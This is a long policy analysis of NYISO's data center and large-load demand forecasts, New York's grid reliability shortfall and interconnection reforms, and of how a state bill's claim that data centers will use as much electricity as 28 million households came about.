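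### How NYISO turns requests into a forecast

NYISO first models how much electricity homes and businesses will use in each of the state's eleven zones, based on population, income, employment and appliance efficiency. It then subtracts the effect of efficiency programs and rooftop solar panels and adds demand from electric vehicles, electric heating and individual large loads.

The large loads in the baseline are "certain" projects from the queue and some from outside it. NYISO chooses them case by case, according to *Power Trends 2026*. Its planners judge which projects are mature enough to include, how quickly their demand will grow, and how much of it they could and would cut when the grid is under strain. They make these judgments even for projects whose connection studies are unfinished.

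Of the 51 projects in NYISO's queue on 1 May 2026, 33 had not yet completed the system impact study. Another 14 had an approved study, three were waiting for or going through a facilities study with the utility, and one was under construction.

NYISO calls this "project‑specific judgment". Outsiders can't easily check it because the Gold Book gives large loads by zone and year without naming the projects or listing which requests NYISO accepted, reduced or left out. The Gold Book includes a warning that the forecast may use different dates and megawatts from those in the queue.

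Micron's chip factories near Syracuse show how the adjustment can work. The company's two requests total 1,056 MW, and the baseline forecast for large loads in the central New York zone is the same in 2035, so NYISO almost certainly included Micron at its full requested size. But it spread the demand over a decade, with the zone's large loads rising from 72 MW in 2026 to 288 MW in 2028, 653 MW in 2030 and the full amount only in 2035.

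If NYISO accepted Micron's requests in full, the large gap between the queue and the forecast must come from other projects.

NYISO's 2025 Gold Book has a separate table for projects that can reduce their demand. It lists 685 MW of "flexible" load from 2026 onward, all in western and northern New York. NYISO does not subtract this load from the baseline, which includes the full demand of every project. If all the flexible sites shut down during the summer peak, large loads in 2035 would draw 1,882 MW instead of 2,567 MW.

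Most of that flexibility comes from older sites. NYISO counted 416 of the 466 MW in 2025 as flexible, but only 269 of the 2,101 MW it expected large loads to add by 2035. *Power Trends* explains that chip factories and many data centers may be largely unable to reduce their demand, so planners have to assume these sites will need full power when the grid is most strained.

### Data centers and chip factories in the total

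Micron would account for 1,056 MW, or 41 percent, of the baseline forecast's large-load demand in 2035, and for 39 percent of the electricity those loads use that year.

Data centers account for at most the other 1,511 MW, or 59 percent, and probably less, because that remainder may also include cryptocurrency mines, hydrogen plants and other factories. Modo Energy (2026), which sells analysis of electricity markets, describes the large loads in the forecast as "overwhelmingly data centers and semiconductor fabs" (chip factories). If that is right, data centers make up most of the 1,511 MW, although Modo Energy may be counting cryptocurrency mines as data centers.

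Subtracting the 466 MW of demand in 2025 leaves growth of 1,045 MW outside central New York. This is the closest match to the increase in finding 3, but the bill's figure of 9,000 MW is almost nine times as large.

If the higher case includes Micron at the same size as in the baseline, the other projects would account for up to 3,246 MW in 2035, about three-quarters of the total and a larger share than in the baseline. Micron is already at full size in the baseline, so any further growth has to come from the other projects.

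### The forecasts published in 2026

In April 2026, NYISO lowered several of its other assumptions about future demand. The 2025 Gold Book assumed that about 75 percent of homes would use electricity as their main source of heat by 2050, and that more than six million electric vehicles would be on the road by 2040. NYISO's *2026 Gold Book Forecast Graphs* (2026) lowered these figures to roughly 50 percent and four million.

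The forecast for large loads went up. *2026 RNA* (Popa and Burrell, 2026), a July presentation of a NYISO reliability study that used the 2026 Gold Book, puts new large loads at about 2,700 MW by 2036. *Power Trends*, published in June, gives a 2040 figure of up to about 2,880 MW of the 12,670 MW in the queue.

Both figures cover only new demand, so the comparable figures in the 2025 edition are its growth forecasts of 2,106 MW by 2036 and 2,119 MW by 2040. NYISO therefore raised its forecast by 28 percent for 2036 and by 36 percent for 2040. The real increase may be somewhat larger, because a site that opened between the two editions would have moved from new demand to existing demand. At the load factor of 0.85 used earlier, the new large loads would use about 20 TWh a year in 2036 and between 21 and 22 TWh in 2040.

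The queue of requests more than doubled between July 2025 and May 2026, while the forecast rose by about a third. NYISO's planners knew about the new requests and evidently concluded that most of them would not become demand by 2040.

The data center share of the new forecast is again uncertain. If NYISO still includes Micron at 1,056 MW, the other new projects total about 1,640 MW by 2036 and 1,820 MW by 2040. Even if all of them are data centers, they equal at most 17 percent of the roughly 11,000 MW that data centers had requested by May.

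NYISO considers much higher demand possible. Its 2026 higher-demand case adds large loads that are not in the baseline, and *Power Trends* warns that "numerous additional large load proposals could quickly advance" and start operating within ten years.

### Requests and forecasts compared

The next table compares the requests with the forecasts. The percentages show the size of each figure relative to today's grid, using a summer peak of 31,648 MW. Sealander (2026), in *2027-2028 IRM PBC*, gives that peak as NYISO's autumn 2025 forecast for the planning year that began in May 2026. The percentages don't show large loads' share of demand in 2035 or 2040, when the peak will be higher.

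| Figure | What it covers | MW | Share of a 31,648 MW peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 3 of the bill | Data center requests | More than 9,000 | 28% |
| Spreadsheet behind the March op-ed | Data center requests | About 9,500 | 30% |
| Later version of the spreadsheet, May 2026 | Data center requests | About 11,000 | 35% |
| Queue on 1 May 2026 | Requests from all large loads | 12,670 | 40% |
| 2025 lower case for 2035 | All large loads, existing and new | 2,018 | 6% |
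| 2025 baseline for 2035 | All large loads, existing and new | 2,567 | 8% |
| 2025 baseline for 2035, without Micron | The most that data centers could account for | 1,511 | 5% |
| 2025 higher case for 2035 | All large loads, existing and new | 4,302 | 14% |
| 2026 forecast for 2036 | New large loads | About 2,700 | 9% |
| 2026 forecast for 2040 | New large loads | Up to about 2,880 | 9% |

The bill's figure of 9,000 MW is 3.5 times the 2025 baseline forecast for 2035 and just over twice the higher forecast. Both ratios understate the gap, because the forecasts include chip factories and existing sites and the bill's figure does not.

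### The margin for summer 2026

The 2025 Gold Book puts New York's total supply for summer 2025 at 40,910 MW, including long-term imports and reductions by customers paid to cut their demand. That is 9,439 MW more than the forecast peak of 31,471 MW.

Most of that isn't spare. Some power plants are always out of service, wind and solar farms rarely produce their full output, and operators have to keep reserves ready in case a large plant or line fails. In Sealander's modeling for the 2027–2028 planning year, New York needs installed capacity about 26 percent above its summer peak to meet its reliability standard.

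NYISO also calculates a margin for each summer, the supply it expects to have left after meeting peak demand and its reserve requirement in normal weather. For 2026 that margin was 417 MW. *Power Trends* calls the current margins the narrowest in recent years, and its chart of summer margins since 2018 includes one of 2,227 MW.

The 417 MW margin already allows for the large loads that NYISO expected to be running that summer. But a single unexpected 500 MW data center, the size Stream Data Centers wants for its site in Genesee County, would have exceeded that margin if it had run at full power during the peak.

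Large loads and plant closures both contribute to the small margin. Since 2019, power plants totaling 4.4 GW have shut down in New York, while new plants and upgrades have added only 2.9 GW. NYISO's *2025 Q3 Short Term Reliability Process Report* says its recent quarterly studies show shortages through 2030 unless planned projects are completed. *Power Trends* places these shortages in New York City and on Long Island, far from most of the proposed data centers.

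In the 2025 Gold Book's baseline forecast, the state's summer peak rises by 3,029 MW between 2025 and 2035. Large loads account for all of the increase until 2030 and 69 percent of it over the full decade. Without new large loads, NYISO expected the peak in 2030 to be 31,371 MW, 100 MW lower than in 2025, because rooftop solar and more efficient buildings and appliances would more than offset the growth in other uses.

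Data centers also add to demand in winter, when cold weather can leave gas-fired power plants short of fuel. *Upstate growth and winter fuel risks add urgency to New York’s power planning* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, reported that NYISO's draft reliability assessment that autumn highlighted both problems. Higher winter demand can affect how much capacity the state needs. According to Sealander's figures, a NYISO forecast update raised the modeled summer peak by 376 MW and the winter peak by 732 MW, and the state needed 554 MW more capacity to meet the same standard. That was more than the rise in the summer peak, whereas in earlier updates the extra capacity had usually been less.

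### The shortfall projected for 2033

In November 2026, NYISO published its latest Reliability Needs Assessment, a study of whether the grid will meet reliability standards up to ten years ahead. It projects a statewide supply shortfall starting in 2033, the first NYISO has ever projected, according to *ISO projects statewide power shortfall for first time* (Post Journal, 2026). *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033* (Walton, 2026) puts the shortfall at about 225 MW in 2033 and 1,850 MW by 2036.

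Under the standard behind those numbers, New York's grid should have too little supply to meet demand on no more than 0.1 days a year on average, or one day in ten years. In the preliminary results that Popa and Burrell presented in July, the expected number of such days was 0.074 in 2032, 0.115 in 2033 and 0.596 in 2036. The last figure is a rate of about six days in ten years.

These results already account for emergency measures such as voltage reductions, imports from neighboring regions and public appeals to save electricity. Without emergency imports, the state would miss the standard in every year from 2027.

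NYISO measures the shortfall as the amount of "perfect capacity" needed to bring the risk back to the limit. Perfect capacity comes from hypothetical power plants that never break down or run out of fuel, so the state would need more than 1,850 MW of real plants to close the 1,850 MW gap in 2036.

Popa and Burrell named three especially influential factors: the 2,700 MW of new large loads, about 2,600 MW of supply at risk because power plants are aging, and the planned retirement of 517 MW of small gas plants owned by the New York Power Authority. The study also assumed that less emergency help would be available from other regions, with the limit on imports falling to 2,500 MW by 2036.

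A data center that runs at constant power roughly cancels out an equal amount of perfect capacity, meaning capacity that is always available. The 2,700 MW of new large loads in the forecast is therefore big enough to account for the whole 1,850 MW gap, but so is the supply at risk from aging plants. It would be wrong to attribute the shortfall to data centers alone, especially since Micron, a chipmaker, probably accounts for more than a third of the new load.

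The assessment also found that New York City and the Lower Hudson Valley will fall short of a separate standard from 2032, according to Headwaters Wire's *New York grid operator identifies statewide supply shortfall beginning in 2033* (2026). That standard tests whether the grid can keep supplying customers after losing a major line or power plant. New transmission lines within New York would not fix the statewide shortage, because no part of the state would have enough power to send through them. NYISO will now ask companies to propose solutions, and the utilities responsible must offer a backup plan.

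*When data centers use power could shape New York’s grid shortfall* (Fingerlakes1.com, 2026) reports that, in NYISO's modeling, the shortfall would be considerably smaller if new data centers could cut their power use when the grid is under the most strain. Most developers in the queue have so far offered less flexibility than this would require.

The shortfall is also sensitive to errors in the forecast of large loads. If developers built 2,000 MW more of these loads than NYISO expects by 2036, with no added supply, the shortfall would roughly double. Total large-load demand would still be far below what developers have requested.

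## How much of the requested demand gets built

NYISO's forecast is a better guide to how much power New York's data centers will draw in 2035 than its queue is. Developers can enter the queue cheaply and leave it freely, and NYISO expects that most of the requested demand will not appear by 2040. The forecast may still be too low, because NYISO raised it in 2026, forecasters nationwide underestimated recent growth, and New York has little experience with large data centers.

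### New York's record so far

According to Potomac Economics, the consulting firm that serves as NYISO's market monitor, about 500 MW of large loads, mostly cryptocurrency mines, entered service in New York in the past decade. In March 2026, the queue held more than 12 GW.

Dividing the first number by the second gives about 4 percent, but this is not a completion rate, because most of the 12 GW entered the queue in 2025 and developers have had little time to build it. The 1,000 MW project in East Fishkill, for example, has a target date of October 2028. Calculating a completion rate would require following every request from a given year, including those that developers later withdrew, and comparing the power requested with the power eventually used. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025) identifies the lack of historical data on many of these new facilities as a problem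 for forecasters across the country.

Developers built an average of 50 MW a year over the past decade. At that pace, they would need 190 years to build 9,500 MW. In its 2025 baseline forecast, NYISO expects large loads to grow by 2,101 MW between 2025 and 2035. That is about four times the past decade's pace, but still much less than the amount in the queue.

### Why requests overstate demand

A developer can get far into the process without spending much. NYISO's study requires a $150,000 deposit, and National Grid estimates that the facilities study that follows costs $200,000 to $500,000. The total is at most $650,000, or about 0.003 percent of the $19 billion that Food & Water Watch says one 500 MW data center project costs. A developer who is unsure about a site therefore has good reason to apply and decide later.

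Some developers apply in several places for a project they intend to build only once. If they apply in different states, each grid operator or utility counts the project's full demand. NYISO's public list doesn't show how often this happens in New York. The changes that federal regulators want NYISO to consider include a requirement that applicants disclose similar requests pending for the same customer, according to Gilbraith and Stuart. Georgia Power, a utility that expects rapid growth in demand, allows in its forecasts for the chance that a customer will choose another utility, according to *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a report by the consulting firm Grid Strategies.

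Even a finished data center may never reach its requested peak. Developers have reason to request the most power they might need, because a later increase can mean another application. Wilson and colleagues recommend that forecasters separately estimate the share of projects that will open and the share of the expected peak that those projects will draw. If projects accounting for half of the requested megawatts open and draw 80 percent of what they requested, demand reaches 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent, of the total requested.

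Average use is lower still. Dominion, the utility that serves much of Virginia, reported a load factor of 82 percent for its large data centers in 2024, and Duke Energy plans for 80 percent. Those figures support the 0.8 used above to compare data centers with households. Some utilities may assume load factors as high as 100 percent, which Wilson and colleagues call unrealistic. Assuming too high a load factor inflates forecasts of annual electricity use but doesn't change the forecast peak.

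Developers also compete for land, local approval, equipment and money. A court decision stopped the earlier data center plan at the STAMP site in Genesee County for reasons unrelated to the grid. Manufacturers can ship only so many computer chips in a year, too few for developers to fill every site proposed in New York and the rest of the country.

### The market monitor's criticism of the process

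NYISO MMU treats the size of the queue as a smaller problem than how little anyone can do with the information in it. State and local authorities approve the sites, but no formal process warns them when a new data center would make the grid unreliable.

NYISO also has to plan without knowing which projects will open. If it leaves proposed projects out of its studies, it may find out too late that the state needs more supply. Including speculative projects, though, may lead it to keep old power plants open or arrange for new plants and lines that nobody needs, and electricity customers would pay for them.

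The monitor also objects that the current rules don't distinguish customers who always need power from those who can go without it for a few hours. A cryptocurrency mine might pass NYISO's study because its owner plans to shut it down when demand peaks. The owner could later convert it into a data center that must run constantly, and it is unclear whether any rule would require a new study. Greenidge, which has mined bitcoin at Dresden, did file a new request for its planned data center, but that project also needs more power.

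Potomac Economics recommends that NYISO calculate how much inflexible demand each part of the grid could take before reliability problems begin. Utilities and the state could then limit new connections or attach conditions to them. It also argues that new power plants for data centers should be built under contracts with the data centers or by investors who accept the risk, and that NYISO should not commit other customers' money to serve demand that may never arrive.

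NYISO can't fix the process alone, because utilities and state and local governments control most of it. The Public Service Commission has opened its own proceeding on large-load connections. According to a summary by the solar trade group NYSEIA, the commission recognized the risk that a developer might cancel after a utility had begun to invest, and it will consider readiness requirements and better queue management.

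### NYISO's proposed reforms

In February 2026, NYISO began discussing changes to its process for connecting large electricity users with utilities, developers and other interested parties. It planned to file the changes in December, according to *NYISO Considers Revisions to Large Load Interconnection Process*, an article by the New York law firm Harris Beach Murtha.

On 18 June, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets and interstate transmission, ordered NYISO and other grid operators either to defend their existing rules for large loads or to propose new ones. The law firm Barclay Damon notes that, according to FERC's order, NYISO had not yet proposed any rule changes to deal with the problem.

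Gilbraith and Stuart presented NYISO's plan on 23 July. It would apply in full to new sites of 50 MW or more on lines above 69 kilovolts. Developers would pay an application fee, then a study deposit, then a "readiness deposit" before the facilities study, and would give the utility financial security during that study. At two points they would have 15 days to decide whether to continue, and they could ask for less power. NYISO would spend 90 days screening and modeling each project and another 90 on the impact study. The screening would check whether the state has enough supply for the new demand, a test missing from the current process.

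A completed study would expire if the developer did not sign an agreement with the utility within 365 days, or signed one and then made no meaningful progress. The developer would then have to submit a new application. At present a request can stay in the queue for years, as Greenidge's has since 2018.

Projects that would worsen a shortage could still connect if they accepted interruptible service, which NYISO calls "non-firm". These customers would have to bid for their electricity every hour, at no more than $200 per megawatt-hour. When the grid came under strain and prices rose above that, NYISO would cut their supply, down to zero if necessary. It would therefore leave them out of the studies that determine how much capacity the state needs. They would still pay a fee toward the reserve margin, the capacity that the state keeps above its expected peak demand.

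NYISO also proposed a public web page, updated monthly, listing each project's size, type, location and status. The current lists leave out the type. Developers would have to request a review before adding more than 10 MW or changing how a site operates, which would address the monitor's concern about converted cryptocurrency mines.

On 14 August, FERC (2026) paused its case for 90 days so that NYISO could finish its proposal by 16 November. *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026) lists NYISO among six operators that filed new rules between 13 and 19 November. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) gives 16 November as the date of the major operators' filings. The version NYISO filed may differ from the July plan and needs FERC's approval.

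FERC might not approve NYISO's interruptible service. In October, it rejected most of a plan from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from the mid-Atlantic coast to Chicago. PJM wanted to cut power to large loads that had not arranged matching new generation. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that FERC found this intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. NYISO's service has a similar purpose, but FERC may view it differently because customers would choose it after the impact study, as an alternative to upgrades.

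If the rules take effect, the queue will probably shrink as developers drop weak projects, and what remains will be a better guide to future demand. The sample schedule in the July plan has the first group of projects entering the new process in 2027. The proposed rules did not affect the 9,000 MW figure in the bill.

### The Grid Strategies estimate

Utilities elsewhere also turn requests into forecasts, and Wilson and colleagues tested whether those utilities filter out enough of the requests. They collected the forecasts that utilities and grid operators file with FERC, updated one with newer figures, and found that the national summer peak was expected to rise by 166 GW between 2025 and 2030. They attributed about 90 GW of that increase to data centers, based on details the utilities published and some judgment, because not every utility breaks down its forecast.

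They then compared the 90 GW with estimates that don't depend on utilities. The investment bank TD Cowen had used expected shipments of data center chips to project 65 GW of new demand by 2030. Cleanview, which tracks individual projects, listed about 60 GW due to open before 2029. Other analysts' estimates were also well below 90 GW. Wilson and colleagues concluded that growth was unlikely to be much more than 65 GW, so the utilities had overstated it by roughly 25 GW, or about 40 percent.

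The estimate relies on TD Cowen's projection, which dates from mid-2024 and is old for this industry, and on Cleanview's data, which may not cover every project. Wilson told Utility Dive that significant growth would probably arrive as forecast, though data centers made its size harder to estimate.

PJM's experience also suggests that forecasts overstate demand, but by less, at least in the short term. *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand* (Behr, 2026) reports that PJM lowered its forecast in January 2026 after looking more closely at which data centers were likely to need power. Bloomberg's *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* (2026) reports that the forecast peak for summer 2027 fell from about 164 GW to 160 GW, a cut of just over 2 percent.

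This evidence doesn't justify taking 40 percent off NYISO's forecast. The estimate is a national total, and New York is not among the ten areas where Wilson and colleagues found the most expected growth. NYISO also picks projects one by one and already leaves out most of the requested power.

The national figure is more useful as a check on the queue. Nearly all the requests on NYISO's list at the end of 2025 had target dates by 2030. If the country adds 65 GW of data center demand by then, the 9,500 MW proposed in New York would be about 15 percent of it. New York has few data centers today and accounts for about 4 percent of the national summer peak. A 4 percent share of the added demand would be about 2,600 MW. This comparison is crude because data centers aren't spread evenly across the country, but it makes the full 9,500 MW look very unlikely by 2030. It is also consistent with more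 growth than NYISO's 2025 baseline, in which large loads outside central New York grow by only about 890 MW by 2030.

### Forecasts that proved too low

Forecasters have made the opposite mistake more recently. In 2022, utilities and grid operators expected the national peak to grow by 18 GW by 2025. By 2025 they put that growth at 25 GW, more than a third higher. Their five-year forecasts have risen every year since:

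| Year of forecast | Expected growth in the national summer peak over five years |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 GW |
| 2023 | 38 GW |
| 2024 | 64 GW |
| 2025 | 166 GW |

Estimates from outside the utilities have also risen. *Powering Intelligence 2026*, from EPRI, a research institute that works with the power industry, projects a range for data centers' 2030 electricity demand that is 60 percent higher than in EPRI's earlier scenarios. EPRI based the new range on operating sites, construction in progress and announced plans. The increase weakens the case for using a 2024 projection as a benchmark.

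NYISO's 2026 forecast for new large loads was also about a third higher than its 2025 forecast. A year earlier, NYISO had raised its forecast for average growth in the summer peak over the first ten years from 0.8 percent a year in the 2024 Gold Book to 1.0 percent in the 2025 edition. Large loads may explain that rise, since they account for most of the ten-year growth in the 2025 edition, but the growth rates alone can't confirm it because they cover every kind of customer. Expected growth in the winter peak fell from 3.2 to 2.7 percent a year between the same two editions.

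The queue can also understate future demand, because it leaves out projects that nobody has proposed yet. In 2022 it held six projects totaling 1,045 MW. NYISO now expects about 2,700 MW of new large loads by 2036, more than two and a half times that amount. Today's queue could overstate what its current projects will need and still miss some of the demand in 2040.

Past underestimates don't prove that the current forecasts are too low, because forecasters in 2026 already knew about the rush of requests that came after the 2022 forecasts. Large-load forecasts can change by a third or more in a year, so a single number for 2035 should have a wide margin on both sides.

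### Completion rates of 10, 25 and 50 percent

The table below applies three completion rates to the 9,500 MW from the March op-ed, with the full amount for comparison. The completion rate here is the share of requested megawatts that becomes actual peak demand, so it accounts for projects that never open and projects that open but draw less than their developers requested. The last column compares the data centers' annual electricity use, at a load factor of 0.8, with what New York households used in 2024.

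| Completion rate | Peak demand | Share of a 31,648 MW summer peak | Use in a year | Compared with household use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 MW | 3% | 6.7 TWh | 13% |
| 25% | 2,375 MW | 8% | 16.6 TWh | 33% |
| 50% | 4,750 MW | 15% | 33.3 TWh | 65% |
| 100% | 9,500 MW | 30% | 66.6 TWh | 131% |

At first sight, 25 percent matches NYISO's 2025 baseline best, since 2,375 MW is close to the 2,567 MW it forecast for 2035. But that forecast includes Micron's chip factories and sites already running in 2025. Without them, the baseline leaves 1,045 MW of growth, or 11 percent of the requests. **The 10 percent rate is therefore the match.**

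The next table does the same for NYISO's other forecasts, assuming each includes Micron at its full 1,056 MW. The results are maximums, because some of the remaining growth may come from factories or cryptocurrency mines.

| NYISO forecast | New large loads other than Micron | Share of 9,500 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 baseline for 2035 | 1,045 MW | 11% |
| 2026 forecast for 2036 | About 1,640 MW | 17% |
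| 2026 forecast for 2040 | About 1,820 MW | 19% |
| 2025 higher case for 2035 | 2,780 MW | 29% |

NYISO's newer forecast falls about midway between the 10 and 25 percent build rates, and its 2025 higher case is a little above 25 percent. A 50 percent rate exceeds any forecast in the 2025 Gold Book. Even at its 2043 maximum, the higher case includes only about 3,690 MW of new large loads besides Micron, or 39 percent of the requested demand.

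### Why planners may prepare for more than they expect

Planning only for the expected case is risky because the state may run short of power if NYISO's demand forecast is too low, and customers may pay for plants and lines they don't need if it is too high.

Timing makes the risk of a shortage worse. NYISO MMU warns that developers can complete some large loads faster than anyone can build the power plants and batteries to supply them. In late 2025, Wilson and colleagues counted 16 data centers of about a gigawatt or more scheduled to open in the United States in 2026 and 2027. About half were already under construction, while buyers of new gas plants and transmission equipment faced long waits. New York has added only 2.9 GW from new plants and upgrades since 2019, or roughly 0.4 GW a year. At that rate, adding 4,750 MW would take more than a decade, even if no more old plants closed.

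According to the monitor, data center developers might keep building even when payments to power plants have risen to levels that signal a shortage. New York pays the plants to be available when the grid needs them, and the payments rise as supply gets tight. Higher payments should attract new plants and discourage new demand.

NYISO's latest reliability study already projects a shortfall of 1,850 MW by 2036, assuming roughly 1,640 MW of new large loads besides Micron. If 25 percent of the 9,500 MW of data centers were built by then and the state added no further supply, the shortfall would grow to about 2,600 MW. At 50 percent, it would be nearly 5,000 MW. These rough sums treat every extra megawatt as constant demand. Interruptible service would reduce the shortfalls, because NYISO could cut off the customers on it first.

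Legislators also have reason to look beyond the expected case because a state has the most influence over a data center before it issues the permits. S9144 would have left existing permits in force. A legislator could reasonably ask what would happen at a completion rate of 25 or 50 percent without believing that either was likely.

A utility that builds a line for a data center can be left with the cost if the developer cancels, and may try to recover it from other customers. The state could prepare for high demand without building for it by requiring larger deposits, making new data centers arrange their own supply, or letting them connect only if they agree to shut down when power is short. These conditions would cost other customers little if most of the requested projects never open.

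## The national electricity figure: 28 million households

Finding 2 understates the growth it describes. If American data centers tripled their 2023 electricity use, they would consume about as much as 50 million average households. The bill's figure of 28 million households is an estimate for AI servers alone, which Food & Water Watch published in March 2025. The group and then the bill's sponsors reworded it, which changed its meaning.

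### The calculation behind the number

The figure matches one in Food & Water Watch's *A No Brainer* (2025), a fact sheet on AI's energy and water use. The group estimated that AI in the United States could consume around 300 TWh a year by 2028, enough for "over 28 million American households". The fact sheet's endnotes cite page 49 of a December 2024 report by the federal Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for the electricity figure and an EIA web page for household use.

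That page, EIA's *Energy use in homes*, puts the average American household at about 10,500 kWh a year:

300 TWh ÷ 10,500 kWh = 28.6 million households.

Other federal averages give nearly the same answer. EIA's *How much electricity does an American home use?* lists average annual use of 10,791 kWh per residential customer in 2022, which gives 27.8 million households. The 2023 average of 855 kWh a month gives 29.2 million.

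The division is sound for average American homes. At New York's lower average, 300 TWh would supply about 44 million.

### Berkeley's projections for 2028

The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated that U.S. data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity. It projected that they would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7 to 12 percent.

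The researchers used shipment data to estimate how many servers, storage drives and network devices were running, then multiplied those numbers by each device's average power and the hours in a year. They then added the electricity for cooling and other building systems. Because this method counts equipment rather than developers' requests for power, it avoids including projects that may never open, which is the main problem with adding up New York's queue. Its weakness is a lack of direct measurements. Few operators publish their energy use, so the researchers had to rely heavily on market analysts' data.

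Most of the uncertainty about 2028 concerns AI servers, which contain graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips. Shehabi and colleagues varied the number of GPUs that manufacturers would ship. They assumed that AI servers would work for 75 to 85 percent of the year and, while working, would draw 60 to 80 percent of the maximum power the manufacturer specifies. They also varied the type and efficiency of cooling. Their totals exclude cryptocurrency mining, which they estimated separately.

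The text of page 49 has no figure of 300 TWh. It gives 240 to 380 TWh for all servers in 2028, next to a chart that divides the total by type of server. Food & Water Watch also cites *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which was updated after the Berkeley report came out and puts the projection for AI servers at 150 to 300 TWh. That reading is plausible because it leaves 80 to 90 TWh for conventional servers, which used nearly 60 TWh in 2023.

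300 TWh is the top of the range for AI servers. Food & Water Watch wrote "around 300" and left out the lower end, which would have given about 14 million households.

The 300 TWh is below the lowest projection for data centers as a whole because it excludes conventional servers, storage, networks and cooling. Storage and networks raise the 240 to 380 TWh for servers to 285 to 425 TWh, and cooling and other building systems add 15 to 35 percent. The result is about 328 to 574 TWh, close to Berkeley's published total of 325 to 580 TWh.

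### From AI servers to all data centers

The tripling was originally a separate projection. In its announcement of the report, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2025) said that data centers' load was "projected to double or triple by 2028". The projected range is 1.8 to 3.3 times the 2023 level, so a tripling is near the top. Food & Water Watch also presented a tripling as the high end in its fact sheet, writing that energy demand would rise "up to threefold between 2023 and 2028".

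Food & Water Watch's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) combined the two numbers a month later. The group wrote that energy demand from AI servers and data centers "may triple in the next five years" and presented the 300 TWh as a consequence. Five years from April 2025 is 2030, not 2028. The 300 TWh doesn't follow from a tripling either. AI servers used just over 40 TWh in 2023, so reaching 300 TWh would be roughly a sevenfold increase.

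The biggest change came on 8 December 2025, when more than 230 organizations asked Congress for a national moratorium. Their letter, Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), warned of "a tripling of data centers in the next five years". It left out the words "energy demand" and applied the household comparison to all data centers. It also raised the figure to about 30 million households. The group may have rounded up 28.6 million or started from Berkeley's lowest total of 325 TWh, which equals 31 million households.

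Food & Water Watch's New York release from the same day, *50+ New York Groups Call for Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025), also uses the 28 million households figure and the 2028 date. But it attributes the 300 TWh to "AI-supporting data centers", which use electricity for much more than AI servers.

| Date | Text | What uses the electricity | Period | Households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Berkeley report | AI servers, up to about 300 TWh | 2028 | No comparison |
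| March 2025 | *A No Brainer* | AI, around 300 TWh | By 2028 | Over 28 million |
| April 2025 | *Artificial Intelligence* | AI, 300 TWh, linked to a tripling of energy demand | By 2028, with the tripling in five years | Over 28 million |
| 8 December 2025 | New York release | "AI-supporting data centers", 300 TWh | By 2028 | Over 28 million |
| 8 December 2025 | Letter to Congress | All data centers, after their number triples | Next five years | About 30 million |
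| 6 February 2026 | S9144, finding 2 | All data centers, after a "projected tripling" | Next five years | More than 28 million |

Krueger and Gonzalez probably used the letter. Finding 2 in the New York State Senate print shares the phrase "would result in data centers consuming" with it, and finding 4 also says that fossil fuels supply 56 percent of data centers' electricity. The letter doesn't include the figure of 28 million households, so the sponsors must have taken it from somewhere else, most likely another of the group's publications.

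They also added the word "projected". Berkeley's researchers had projected that electricity use would double or triple, but had not projected the number of data centers.

### Electricity use and the number of data centers

A few very large sites can triple a region's data center electricity use. Suppose a region has 100 data centers of 20 MW each, for a total of 2,000 MW. Adding four sites of 1,000 MW each would triple that to 6,000 MW but increase the number of data centers by only 4 percent. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) puts a single new data center at 100 to 1,000 MW, and the average size of planned sites is increasing rapidly.

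Electricity use could rise even if the number of sites fell. According to Shehabi and colleagues, companies' own server rooms used more than 60 percent of server electricity in 2014 but about 10 percent in 2023, as computing moved to large cloud and shared facilities. Total data center electricity use roughly tripled over the same period.

Counting servers doesn't solve the problem, because newer ones use more power. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), Berkeley's update of its 2024 work, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues expect the number of servers in use to grow 57 percent, from 30.9 million in 2024 to about 48.6 million in 2030. They expect electricity use to grow to 3.4 times its 2024 level over the same period. Servers with eight GPUs will soon average more than 4 kW each, which is more than three average American homes use.

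If the sponsors meant that electricity use would triple from 176 TWh, it would reach 528 TWh, equal to the use of about 50 million households. The growth alone would be 352 TWh, or 33.5 million households. Neither figure matches 28 million, although "more electricity than 28 million households" is literally true of both. If the sponsors meant that the number of buildings would triple, calculating a household equivalent would require knowing how large the new buildings would be.

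Tripling could also refer to grid connection capacity. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use only about 50 percent of the capacity they request, partly because operators want spare capacity for equipment failures and maintenance. Utilities report a load factor of about 0.8, which is higher because it compares use with actual peak demand instead of requested capacity.

### Projections published in 2026

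300 TWh now looks low as a 2028 figure for all U.S. data centers. Smith and colleagues estimate that they used 192 TWh in 2024 and expect increases of 22 percent in 2025 and 29 percent in 2026, which would bring this year's total to about 302 TWh. That is about as much as Food & Water Watch expected AI servers to need in 2028. Berkeley's reference case, its central projection, is 464 TWh in 2028 and 649 TWh in 2030.

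The original claim now looks somewhat high for AI servers alone. In the reference case, they use 55 percent of data center electricity in 2030, or about 357 TWh. If their share is no larger in 2028, they will use at most about 255 TWh that year and pass 300 TWh in 2029 or 2030.

Part of the reason is that Berkeley's researchers lowered their estimate of how heavily many AI servers are used. The 2024 report assumed that servers answering users' requests would run at 40 percent of their computing capacity on average. Industry experts told the researchers that this was too high, because operators install enough servers for the busiest hours and leave many idle at other times. The update assumes 20 percent by 2030. For a server that draws 70 percent of its rated power when busy and 20 percent when idle, this change lowers average power from 40 to 30 percent of the rating. Market analysts also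 cut their forecasts of AI chip shipments, though the newer chips use more power.

EPRI's project-based estimate gives a similar range for 2030. Its low scenario includes most of the sites under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. The high scenario includes all the sites in both groups and 30 percent of those in early planning.

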